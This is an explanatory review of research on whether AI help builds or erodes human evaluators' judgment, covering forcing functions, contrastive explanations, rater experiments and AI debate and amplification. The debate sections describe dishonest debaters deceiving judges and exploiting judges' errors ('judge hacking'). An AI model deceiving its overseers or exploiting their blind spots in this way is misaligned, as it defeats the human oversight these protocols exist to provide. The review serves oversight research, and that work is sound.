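Three people have each seen ten verdicts and give the developer's statement as much weight as ten verdicts. The second person heard that the assistant is right 80% of the time and then saw ten correct verdicts, so she perceives its reliability as (10 × 0.8 + 10) / 20 = 0.9.

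| What the developer stated | Correct verdicts out of ten | Perceived reliability | Chance of a check, copyable task | Chance of a check, check-requiring task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10 | 1.0 | 12% | 100% |
| Right 80% of the time | 10 | 0.9 | 27% | 100% |
| Right 80% of the time | 8 | 0.8 | 50% | 100% |

Next, each check leaves a memory trace, which adds one unit of strength to the rule. If she reads the explanation without checking first, she gains only a small fraction of a unit. If that fraction is 0.15, the three people in the table would gain an average of 0.25, 0.38 and 0.58 units from their next claim if the task is copyable, and one full unit each if it requires a check.

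The traces then fade, and those she forms while the rule is still fresh fade faster. The benefits of practice therefore last longer when it is spread out, much as in the Bjorks' account of storage and retrieval strength. The remaining strength determines how likely she is to recognise, months later, that a claim about a reading app calls for the rule she learned from a sports drink example.

If all this is right, people sensibly stop checking an assistant that never errs, so they could learn less from it than from one that sometimes errs. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox.

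Trattner has not tested the theory on people. His figures come from simulations, and he says they are no evidence that people learn this way. He ran the model with 1,000 sets of assumed values, and in each run simulated people practiced on 24 claims and were tested 90 days later. When they could do the task by copying the assistant, and it was always right and had a reputation for being right, they checked 16% of the claims on average. Warning them that the assistant sometimes erred raised this to 40%, even though it made no errors, and real errors raised it to 57%. In the typical run, the warning added 2.4 percentage points to later accuracy, real errors added 3.6, and a task that required checking added 5.8. These gains depend heavily on the assumed values. Across the middle 80% of runs, the gain from the task that required checking ranged from 1.3 to 13.9 points.

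### When doubt should stop mattering

The theory predicts that warning people about the assistant's mistakes will improve their judgment months later if they can complete the task by copying the assistant's verdict, because the warning will lead them to check more. The warning should have no effect if the task already requires them to check. An experiment could test this by giving every group the same verdicts and explanations and varying only the warning and the task.

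The prediction depends on the assumption that people learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. Trattner considers this his riskiest assumption. Under the closest rival theory, someone who doubts the assistant learns more from a check, because she examines the evidence more thoroughly or remembers a correction better after being surprised by it. If so, the warning should help a little even when the task requires a check.

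Telling these theories apart would take a large experiment. When Trattner assumed in his simulation that doubt doubled what people learned from each claim, the warning still added only 0.9 points once checking was compulsory. He estimates that researchers would need about 530 people per group to show that the true difference is smaller than two points, and about 2,100 to show that it is smaller than one. A designer doesn't have to wait for the answer, since both theories predict that making people check will help.

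Another rival explanation is that people who meet a fallible assistant become more suspicious without learning any rule, as Ines did. When Trattner simulated a moderate shift of this kind, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on claims that deserved acceptance and rose by 4.3 points on each of the other two types. Suspicion should also affect judgments of claims that call for a rule nobody practised, while learning should not. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two explanations by including claims that call for practised rules and claims that call for unpractised ones.

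The competing view that matters most to a designer is that people learn from the explanations whether or not they check the evidence first. If so, tasks that require checking would add work without building skill. This is plausible for new raters, since beginners learn well from worked examples, and the medical trainees in the study by He and colleagues improved after a workshop on annotated scans.

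Even if the theory is correct, it applies better to training sessions than to daily rating. Trattner excludes practice without correct feedback and doesn't model what happens to skills people already have, so the theory doesn't cover most of a professional rater's day.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest way to prompt a check is to hide the AI's answer until the evaluator has given her own. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a device that interrupts quick, habitual judgment when someone is making a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such devices in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements and gave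 reasons. Some people saw its suggestions immediately. Depending on the device, others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then revise it if they wished.

Taken together, the three devices reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately. They didn't eliminate it, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so developers shouldn't expect every rater to benefit equally.

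The AI was available throughout, so these results concern assisted judgments. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used a similar task to test whether people also learn. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a given nutrient. Each question depended on knowing one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions about different meals. The first was a pretest, the second came with help, and the third measured what participants had learned. The simulated assistant was always right, but participants were told only that it was right most of the time. Gajos and Mamykina compared each form of help with practice without AI, in which participants were told only whether their answers were correct.

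| Help on the second question | Participants | Better decisions with the help? | Learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | Yes | None detected |
| Own decision first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | Yes | None detected |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

Gajos and Mamykina had expected that people who decided first would learn. In the successful version, people had to do surprisingly little. The explanation "Avocados are a significant source of fat" almost reveals the answer, but they still had to find the avocado and draw the conclusion. When a recommendation supplied the conclusion, they could follow it without thinking about the explanation.

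The three designs were tested in separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned among them, and the third question came in the same session as the second. A fact about avocados is also easier to learn and reuse than a rule about evidence. Still, the positive result was replicated in a second sample, which is true of few findings in this area.

People who decided first and then read a correct explanation from the AI should have learned something, so their failure to learn is awkward for Trattner's theory. In the same experiments, as Trattner notes, people without AI did learn when they answered first and then received a correct explanation as feedback. He says his theory doesn't cover the AI case because the explanation came with the AI's recommendation, before people knew whether they were right. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves out most raters, since their assistant's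 explanation is usually the only one they get.

Deciding before seeing an AI's verdict is a reasonable way to reduce over-reliance, but nobody has shown that it builds skill. Trattner's experiment on health claims and the hint-writing study by Singh and colleagues don't settle whether it does.

### Explanations that start from the likely mistake

An assistant could keep its verdict on the screen and change the explanation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting what a person would probably choose and explaining how the AI's choice differs. For the drink claim, the assistant might write that the trial looks convincing because it used random assignment, but that it shows only that the drink worked for the trained athletes who took part. An ordinary explanation would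 justify the verdict "insufficient" without mentioning why someone might think otherwise.

In an experiment with 628 people, explanations that addressed the choice a person was likely to make improved independent decisions more than one-sided explanations did, without making assisted decisions less accurate. This seems to conflict with the nutrition experiments, where people learned nothing from explanations that accompanied a recommendation. Those explanations also drew a contrast, between the two meals, so contrast alone is not enough. Perhaps people pay more attention when an explanation describes the mistake they were about to make. The experiment compared only two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that either teaches more than practice without AI.

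A developer could predict raters' mistakes from its own records. If 60% of raters accept claims like the one about the drink, the assistant can address their reason for accepting them. This would work best on items with verified answers, because the developer first has to know that those raters are wrong.

### Effort, delay and workarounds

Any device that makes people think first also makes them spend longer on the task, and the extra time could explain the benefit. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the two. In their experiment, 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. They did so under one of four conditions:

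- Some had no AI.
- Some had a standard chatbot that would write text for them from the start.
- Some had "Engage-to-Unlock", a chatbot that offered guidance but wouldn't write text until the draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument.
- Some had a time-matched version, which was due to unlock when it had unlocked for someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what the writer had done by then.

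Everyone then did a task close to an evaluator's job, judging eight short AI-written passages about the same four sources. They could consult the summaries but couldn't use AI. Four passages were sound, and the other four misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

| | Minutes writing | Minutes judging |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Standard chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 |
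| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 | 17.4 |
| Time-matched | 27.6 | 20.3 |

Unaided accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences, but the Engage-to-Unlock group worked faster than both the standard and time-matched groups. When people in the Engage-to-Unlock group spotted a flaw, they classified it correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for people who had used the standard chatbot. Across all the flawed passages, including those they missed, they found and correctly classified 44%, compared with 38% in the standard group and 45% in the time-matched group. These last differences could be due to chance.

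The time-matched condition shows that a delay does not ensure engagement. Of the 60 writers whose chatbot unlocked before they finished, only 22 had written enough to earn access, and 16 had written nothing. The Engage-to-Unlock group might therefore have judged faster because of engagement rather than delay. But Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group separately, and a software fault stopped 14 of its 94 members from getting access.

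The people without AI are also hard to fit into this explanation. If early engagement made people faster, they should have been fast too, since they did all their own thinking, but they took 21 minutes to judge the passages. And the Engage-to-Unlock group may have gained only knowledge of those four sources, which wouldn't help an evaluator whose next claim is about something else.

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), the extra step taught people to direct an AI. In the study, 297 workers wrote two briefs with an AI's help. For the first brief, some of them had to state their goals and break the task into parts before the AI would write a draft. These workers wrote better first briefs, and also better second briefs, for which they still had the AI but no longer had the extra step. There was some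 evidence that they also remembered the topics better three days later, but they found the AI more demanding and less helpful. Splitting up a task is close to what the human does in amplification, but the researchers didn't test the workers without AI, so the study can't show whether they became better at judging alone.

Other kinds of friction only make the work harder. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs with six deliberately awkward chatbots. All six made the task longer and more tiring than an ordinary chatbot did, and on average people finished sooner when they wrote without AI. One chatbot blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at opposite ends of the keyboard. Another required prompts of at least 20 words, which one participant reached by typing strings of repeated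 letters.

Chen and Gero later asked people to reproduce what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 after using the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 after writing alone. Of the six designs, a chatbot that only asked questions did best, at about 0.78. The only design that didn't improve recall over the ordinary chatbot made people draft their own answer before it replied, the writing equivalent of deciding first. The study is small, and remembering your own paragraph is a different skill from judging someone else's claim. But it gives another reason to doubt that people learn much from an attempt when a finished answer always follows.

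### What happened with real raters

Jain and colleagues tested several forms of help with checking sentences written by AI, a job that developers need people to do. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them.

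| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in that row and the AI's accuracy. Jain and colleagues confirm that the fall from 61.5% is statistically significant. Quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw only quotations were in much the same position as the participants in the nutrition experiments who had to apply the fact about avocados themselves.

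She still depends on the AI to choose the quotations, and it could leave out the one that mentions the athletes. The AI can also give good quotations with a wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues point out that this makes their measure of over-reliance imprecise, because it counts the help as right or wrong based only on the final verdict.

Showing raters verdicts might work better on easier sentences, where the AI is right more often. If the rates in the table held there, raters who saw verdicts would be more accurate than raters who saw only quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than the raters who saw its verdicts. On these rough figures, showing a verdict is the developer's best option only in the narrow range between the two.

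Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on the cases it got wrong than unaided raters who were offered the same bonus. So the chance of a prize may not explain why the lung-scan trainees kept looking at the scans.

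Another group saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. This group showed no sign of over-reliance, but was right only 64.9% of the time, no better than people working alone.

### Did the raters learn?

Jain and colleagues later ran another wave of experiments with the same pool of raters. Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 hard ones. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest help, which included verdicts, reasoning and the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

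Help can become harmful in this way without any change in the assistant. Suppose a rater copies three verdicts in ten from an AI that is right 60.5% of the time, and judges the rest herself at 74.1%. Her overall accuracy is

0.3 × 60.5% + 0.7 × 74.1% ≈ 70.0%

which matches the observed figure. The same habit would cost a rater who is right 67.3% of the time only two points, and she could make up for them with evidence that she wouldn't have found alone. A better rater loses more by copying and has less to gain from the quotations. Jain and colleagues didn't measure copying directly, so this is only one way to produce the pattern.

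They attribute the rise in unaided accuracy to practice, on their own task and on similar ones for other teams. If that is right, raters can improve on the job. But they also describe the later participants as "higher performing raters", and they compare averages for each wave, not the same people's earlier and later scores. The raters who came back may have been the ones who were already more accurate. For example, if half of the first group had been right 67.5% of the time and the other half 82.7%, the average would have been 75.1%. If only the better half had returned, the average would have risen to 82.7% without anyone improving. A change that extreme is unlikely, but a milder version could account for part of the rise.

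Some of the improvement may also not reflect better judgment. Jain and colleagues marked raters wrong for answering "can't confidently assess" or for saying that a sentence contained nothing to check. A rater who learned to avoid those answers would have scored higher without getting better at weighing evidence. Other raters may have consulted a chatbot, as a quarter or more of Shen and Tamkin's pilot participants did when they were supposed to work alone.

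Learning is still a plausible part of the explanation, although it is unclear what the raters would have learned from. They received feedback on an opening quiz but apparently none on their ratings, and Kornell and Bjork's students got worse under those conditions. However, the raters could search the web, and a good source could show them that their first impression was wrong. Many in the pool had also used the assistant in between, and the average still went up, so there is no sign that a few hours with it made raters as a whole dependent.

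The developer's records could help settle the matter. Comparing each returning rater's scores across the waves would show whether individuals improved. In the second wave, separate groups of raters were assigned different forms of help, and some of these raters presumably worked unaided in the third. If those who had practised with quotations then judged better alone than those who had practised with verdicts, that would be evidence from real rating work that the form of help affects lasting skill. The comparison would be imperfect, because Jain and colleagues let the whole pool join another experiment with quotations between the two waves, and some raters will have dropped out.

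## What debate and amplification ask of a human judge, and what the judge learns

The raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments read the evidence and decided for themselves what mattered in it. Debate and amplification take over most of that work because they are designed for tasks that nobody could check in full. A judge can practise only the work she still does, so what she could learn depends largely on what that work is.

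### How little a debate judge has to check

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by *debate query complexity*. This is the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge can inspect and still be sure of the right verdict, provided that the honest debater plays as well as possible.

Their main tool is *cross-examination*. Think of a computation as a network of tiny steps called gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Alice and Bob disagree about the final result, and they settle it like this:

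1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate where he says she went wrong.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then looks up Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs.
4. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins, unless Bob has pointed out that her own final output contradicts her answer.

Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits, and the judge then reads three more, so

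bits inspected ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a computation of a million steps, this comes to about 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the step to check, and the judge tests the other three. If Bob names an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice wrote 1, the judge can see that the output should be 0, and checking that one step settles the dispute. For a billion steps, she would read about 33 bits and still test only three.

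In a more obvious method, the debaters trace the disagreement back through the network, taking turns to choose which input to follow. The judge has to read every turn, so if the million gates form one long chain, she may have to read a million bits. Cross-examination avoids this by making Alice write everything down and Bob search it.

The judge's share of the work can't shrink much further. If she reads only ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the ones before it, at most about 2^ℓ different bits could affect her verdict. She must therefore read at least log₂(n) bits when the right answer depends on all n bits of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that this logarithmic growth is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, so harder problems in that class don't require much more of the judge's time.

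All of this assumes debaters who can find any error and a judge who never misjudges a step. Debates between people have cast doubt on the first assumption. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe earlier experiments by Barnes and Christiano with tricky physics questions. A dishonest debater could make an argument with so many parts that both debaters knew it was wrong but neither could confidently say where, which would leave Bob unable to name a gate.

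Because debate asks the judge to check so little, each of her judgments has to be very reliable. Suppose she misjudges one step in 100,000. If Alice does a million steps perfectly, about ten will look wrong to the judge, and a dishonest Bob can win by pointing to any one of them. Carro and colleagues call exploiting a judge's weaknesses *judge hacking*, and cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

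### What practice a debate provides

In the sports-drink debate, Bob points to the step where Alice applies the trial's result to adults who don't exercise regularly, and quotes the words "trained athletes". The judge then decides whether that step follows.

This counts as a check, and she had no single verdict to copy because the debaters gave opposite ones. For both reasons, debate requires more of her than an assistant that displays its answer. She has to choose a side, though she can still avoid the work by siding with whoever sounds better.

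Debate is efficient because an opponent tells the judge where to look, but this means she doesn't practise finding the problem herself. After two hundred debates, she may have assessed two hundred objections without thinking of any. If she later has to judge a claim about a reading app by herself, nobody will point to the step that fails, and she will most need the practice that debate didn't give her.

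The judge still gets a fair amount of some kinds of practice. If she needs a few minutes per claim instead of an hour, she can judge many more claims, and she checks something each time. Real debates also involve far more reading than the theory requires. In the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, which averaged about 1,000 words, judges followed arguments and asked questions.

Hearing both sides may teach the judge something. Alice's argument will often contain the mistake the judge was about to make, and Bob's reply explains what is wrong with it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues found that explanations built around a person's likely mistake improved later independent decisions. A good objection also names the flaw in an argument, much as the labels in Kornell and Bjork's study named the artist of each painting.

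But those labels were always correct. A dishonest Bob will complain that the trial lasted only eight weeks as confidently as an honest Bob makes the point about athletes. If nobody tells the judge afterwards who was right, she may remember the bad objection as a good one and apply it to the next claim.

### What practice amplification provides

In amplification, the person has to think of questions such as whom the trial studied. A dependent evaluator no longer thinks to ask this, so amplification could give her better practice at asking questions than debate does. But it gives her less practice at testing answers, because it relies on her accepting X's replies to the smaller questions and combining them.

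Her practice also depends on how finely the work is divided. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied an extreme version called *factored cognition*, in which people work on small pieces of a problem without seeing the whole. With the drink claim, one person might have to say who took part in a trial, and another whom an advertisement is about. A third, the only one who checks anything, would receive both answers and say whether they match. The first two could do this for months without learning that an advertisement can claim more than a trial supports, and they would never find out whether the final verdict was right. Ought wanted to know whether the pieces add up to a good answer, rather than what the workers learn.

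In both amplification and debate, models that imitate the person take over most of her work. Michael and colleagues propose that people first judge debates on a wide range of topics to train an AI judge, then supervise it on new topics and as the debaters improve.

People in that role would see fewer routine cases and more unfamiliar ones. An experienced judge might learn a lot from that mix. A new judge would lack the easy cases that beginners usually need, and as the imitation improved, all judges would have fewer cases to learn from.

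Recchia and colleagues twice tried to teach a model to work like a good human judge, with little success. In their first study, people questioned a chatbot about difficult multiple-choice problems. The researchers later gave GPT-3.5 one conversation from each person and told it to use the same strategy on 72 new problems. The model got 75% right without help and 84.9% with the best conversation. That conversation was long, and the researchers suspect its length simply gave the model more chances to reconsider. In the second attempt, they trained GPT-4o on 72 records of online research by their two most accurate participants, and it did no better than when they asked it the questions directly. Newer models may be much better at this.

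A developer could also use an AI judge without training it to imitate anyone. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 78.9% of questions after reading a debate, while human judges were right on 57.6%. The model had been right on 85.3% before the debate, though the fall could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Both models probably knew most of the answers from their training data, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would judge a question that is new to everyone.

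### Whether debate improves people's verdicts

Three experiments compared human judges in debate and consultancy.

Michael and colleagues used people as debaters. They hired 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Each question was about a science fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters argued for different answers and could back them up with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge stated how likely she thought each answer was, and either asked for another round or stopped. Her score was

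log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked to continue. If she stopped immediately at 90% confidence, she would score −0.15 if she was right and −3.3 if she was wrong, so unjustified confidence was expensive.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o for the debaters and chose a topic on which people already had opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and they assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds in which they could question the AI. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

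Carro and colleagues chose technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They collected verdicts from 507 people across five experiments, two of which tested debate and consultancy in their standard form. Each person in the debate experiment chose between two statements, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again.

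| Task | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | about 50%, then 84% | about 50%, then 74% |
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | 41.3%, then 57.6% | 51.3%, then 48.8% |

Debate did better each time. The debates about stories were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancy, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. An opposing debater seems to help mainly by protecting judges from a persuasive advocate of the wrong answer. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who were right kept their answer only 49% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates.

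The result for unfamiliar technologies is weaker than it looks. Of 92 judges, 19 switched to the right answer after the debate and 4 switched to the wrong one. The improvement is statistically significant, but accuracy started low, partly because the researchers wanted about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the technology. The final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so the judges may have been no better than chance even after the debate. Consultancy, which 80 people tried, raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

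Majority voting helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into panels of three, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Having judges discuss a debate with each other had no detectable benefit.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated its quotations and failed to answer its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

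In debates between people, judges made only about two dozen mistakes, some of which had several causes. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. An honest Bob can therefore quote the words "trained athletes" and still lose because the judge overlooks them. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after a single round, before either debater could reply. In 46%, the honest debater left out important evidence that a better debater might have used.

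### A harder comparison

Consultancy is fairly easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant is usually right, and an evaluator who always agrees with it will do quite well. Recchia and colleagues therefore told people that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and let it argue for its own answers.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine or the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered exactly three of the four correctly. All participants could question it freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers, as in a debate without replies.

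People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, with no detectable loss when it was right. But the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a 16-point gain on those would add only four points overall.

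That quarter matters most to an evaluator, because her job is to catch the errors. The finding still needs a proper test, since the researchers had not planned the analysis. People who read both arguments also assigned less accurate probabilities to their answers, perhaps because they became less willing to trust an AI that was usually right.

Short exchanges have generally done little to help judges. Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one and two turns and found no significant benefit, though their judges could skim the story themselves and so had less to learn from the debaters. The opposing write-ups in the study by Jain and colleagues didn't raise accuracy either. Judges may need to see how each side answers the other.

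Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the exam questions, people were significantly less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. A replication had the same pattern. This pattern suggests that many of them answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

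This strategy can work very well without any checking. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, while the chatbot is right on 60% of questions of every kind. Alone, the person scores 47.5%. Together they score

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%

which beats both, although nobody has examined a single argument. People probably also asked more about the questions they found hardest, so the pattern doesn't mean that questioning the chatbot did harm. But it does mean that a high assisted score can come from knowing some facts and deferring on everything else. Someone who worked this way for months would have had almost no practice at judging.

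### A test on related questions

Unusually, Carro and colleagues tested whether the effect of a debate extends beyond the question debated. In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology.

In one example, two debaters argue about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. One argues that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so restricted an existing market. The other argues that it only funded research and then gave up. The judge then has to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate has convinced her that supersonic airliners existed, she should find this question easier.

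People were right on 50.56% of the original questions before the debate and on 58.43% of the related questions afterwards. The data are too weak to support the paper's suggestion that the benefit of debate carries over. The researchers compared the 58.43% with the 50% expected from guessing, and after correcting for the number of tests, they got a p-value of 1.0. That correction makes the result look weaker than it is, since a simple test without it gives a p-value of about 0.14. Still, their confidence interval, from 49% to 67%, is compatible with either a useful benefit or none.

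They also point out that people did about as well on related questions (58.43%) as others did on the questions they had just seen debated (57.61%). But the confidence interval for this difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 percentage points. Two imprecise results can be close by chance, particularly when neither is clearly better than guessing.

The 50.56% and 58.43% scores are also hard to compare because they come from different questions. If the related questions were easier, scores would rise even if nobody learned anything from the debate. A control group that answered the same related questions after reading about something else would have made the comparison fair.

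Even a clear result would not have been evidence of better judgment. The debaters had instructions to argue in line with a broader position, such as that supersonic aircraft do or don't exist, so people could carry only a fact about aircraft over to the next question. Similarly, someone who learns from a debate that a sports drink has been tested only on athletes could use that fact to answer another question about the same drink. An evaluator who had learned to judge would also ask who took part in the trial of a reading app. And since people answered the related question straight after the debate, the experiment couldn't show whether they would remember even the fact later.

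### What judges learn from many debates

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who judge debates for some time, such as a month, later judge new claims more or less accurately on their own.

Researchers have mostly treated learning by the judge as a nuisance. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate so that one debate couldn't influence how they judged another. Michael and colleagues didn't let anyone judge two questions about the same story, and they list a judge's growing familiarity with a topic among the obstacles to collecting judgments on a large scale. These limits make sense for measuring what a single debate adds, but they make it hard to find out what a judge gains from judging many debates.

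The COVID-19 experiment comes closer, since judges did an average of 8.8 debates each and gave a verdict before every one. Those first verdicts are a series of judgments made without AI help on claims about the same disease. Rahman and colleagues compare them by protocol, prior belief and confidence, but don't focus on whether the judges improved with practice. Comparing the earlier half with the later half would detect only a large change, because the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way even if all 448 judgments were independent. Judges might also have improved by learning about COVID-19 rather than by learning to judge.

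The second study by Recchia and colleagues used a longer series of questions, although it didn't involve debate. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, people stated how confident they were in each answer, read the answer of an AI that was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by the AI. The list didn't help, and the two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time.

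When the AI was wrong, people often became more confident in its answer after looking for evidence online, even when they stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Confirming any part of what the AI had written may have reassured them. An evaluator could spend twenty minutes confirming that the drink trial was randomised and that performance improved, and feel surer of the conclusion without asking who took part.

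Another ten people answered the same questions without any AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the answers pulled people towards the AI's own score of 75%, which would help weak judges and hold back strong ones. The evidence for this is weak, because only ten people worked alone and they were not randomly assigned to do so.

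Each of the 106 freelancers got the questions in a random order, so a comparison of early and late answers would be unusually clean. The published analysis mainly covers differences between groups and changes in confidence within each question. Comparing initial answers over the weeks could show whether people's unaided guesses improved, and comparing final answers could show whether they got better at research with an AI's answer in front of them.

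The experiment by Michael and colleagues gave judges the best conditions for learning. Judges found out the correct answer after every debate and wrote down why they thought they had been right or wrong. The group also met regularly to discuss debates that had gone badly. Kahneman and Klein consider this kind of prompt, clear feedback necessary for skill, and the researchers provided it because they wanted judges to correct their mistakes. They note that it may not be available once an AI debate system is in use.

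The researchers collected 413 sessions from February to August 2023, an average of about 22 for each of the 19 participants. The two most accurate judges were right in all 36 of their debates between people. The researchers report how accuracy varied between judges and between types of session, but not how it changed with experience, so it is unclear whether those two had learned to judge well or were good from the start.

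Learning could also have affected the main result. Consultancy began only in June, when many of the judges already had months of practice. If that practice had made them better at judging in general, it improved the results for consultancy, and the true advantage of debate is larger than 10 points. But the judges were used to debates and new to consultancy, which would have favoured debate. The researchers adjusted for which judges took part in each condition, but that doesn't account for changes in the same judge over time.

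Michael and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could check whether judges improved from one debate to the next. That would still measure assisted accuracy. Without debaters, a judge who hasn't read the story has to guess, and she will be right about half the time however skilled she has become. To measure her unaided accuracy, researchers would have to give her the evidence in a new case and let her work through it alone.

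Notes from the group's feedback sessions give some idea of what the judges learned. Some of the advice would be useful with any source, such as asking for the lines around a quotation, asking for evidence against the other answer, and putting the best case for that answer to the consultant to see how he replies. Someone who acquired these habits would probably be a better evaluator even without debaters, since she could look for missing context herself.

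Other advice worked because GPT-4 was bad at deception. Judges learned to ask it about the answer it was opposing, since its replies often revealed the deception, and to distrust arguments with few quotations. A more capable model wouldn't make those mistakes. Judges also can't question a drink company's advertisement, so they could get much better at catching GPT-4 in a lie and still not notice that the people in the trial were athletes.

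## How difficulty could be built into debate and amplification

A debate judge gets little practice at finding flaws because the debaters find them for her. Weakening the debaters would give her more practice, but it would also produce worse verdicts, and the developer needs good ones. The developer could instead ask her for two judgments, one for practice before the AI has told her much and another after the full debate. The practice judgment takes extra time, but the model is trained only on the second, which she makes with the AI's full help.

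No published study seems to have tried a complete protocol of this kind. In the table below, "tested" means researchers tried an element on people judging AI outputs or using AI advice. "Borrowed" means the evidence comes from students, trainees or other workers, and "untested" means the element is only a proposal.

| Where difficulty enters | What the evaluator does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI speaks | Commits to a judgment and gives a reason | Tested: reduces over-reliance, not shown to build skill |
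| In what the AI shows | Sees evidence first, then arguments, and any verdict last | Evidence alone tested on raters; this order untested |
| In the question | Names the flaw that decides the claim | Untested |
| After the judgment | Reads an explanation from an independent source | Borrowed |
| Across weeks | Gets spaced practice and less help as she improves | Borrowed |

Nobody has tested how any of these designs affect professional evaluators months later. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gives reason for modest hopes, because it notes that restricting an AI's answers has prevented losses in later performance but hasn't yet produced gains over having no AI.

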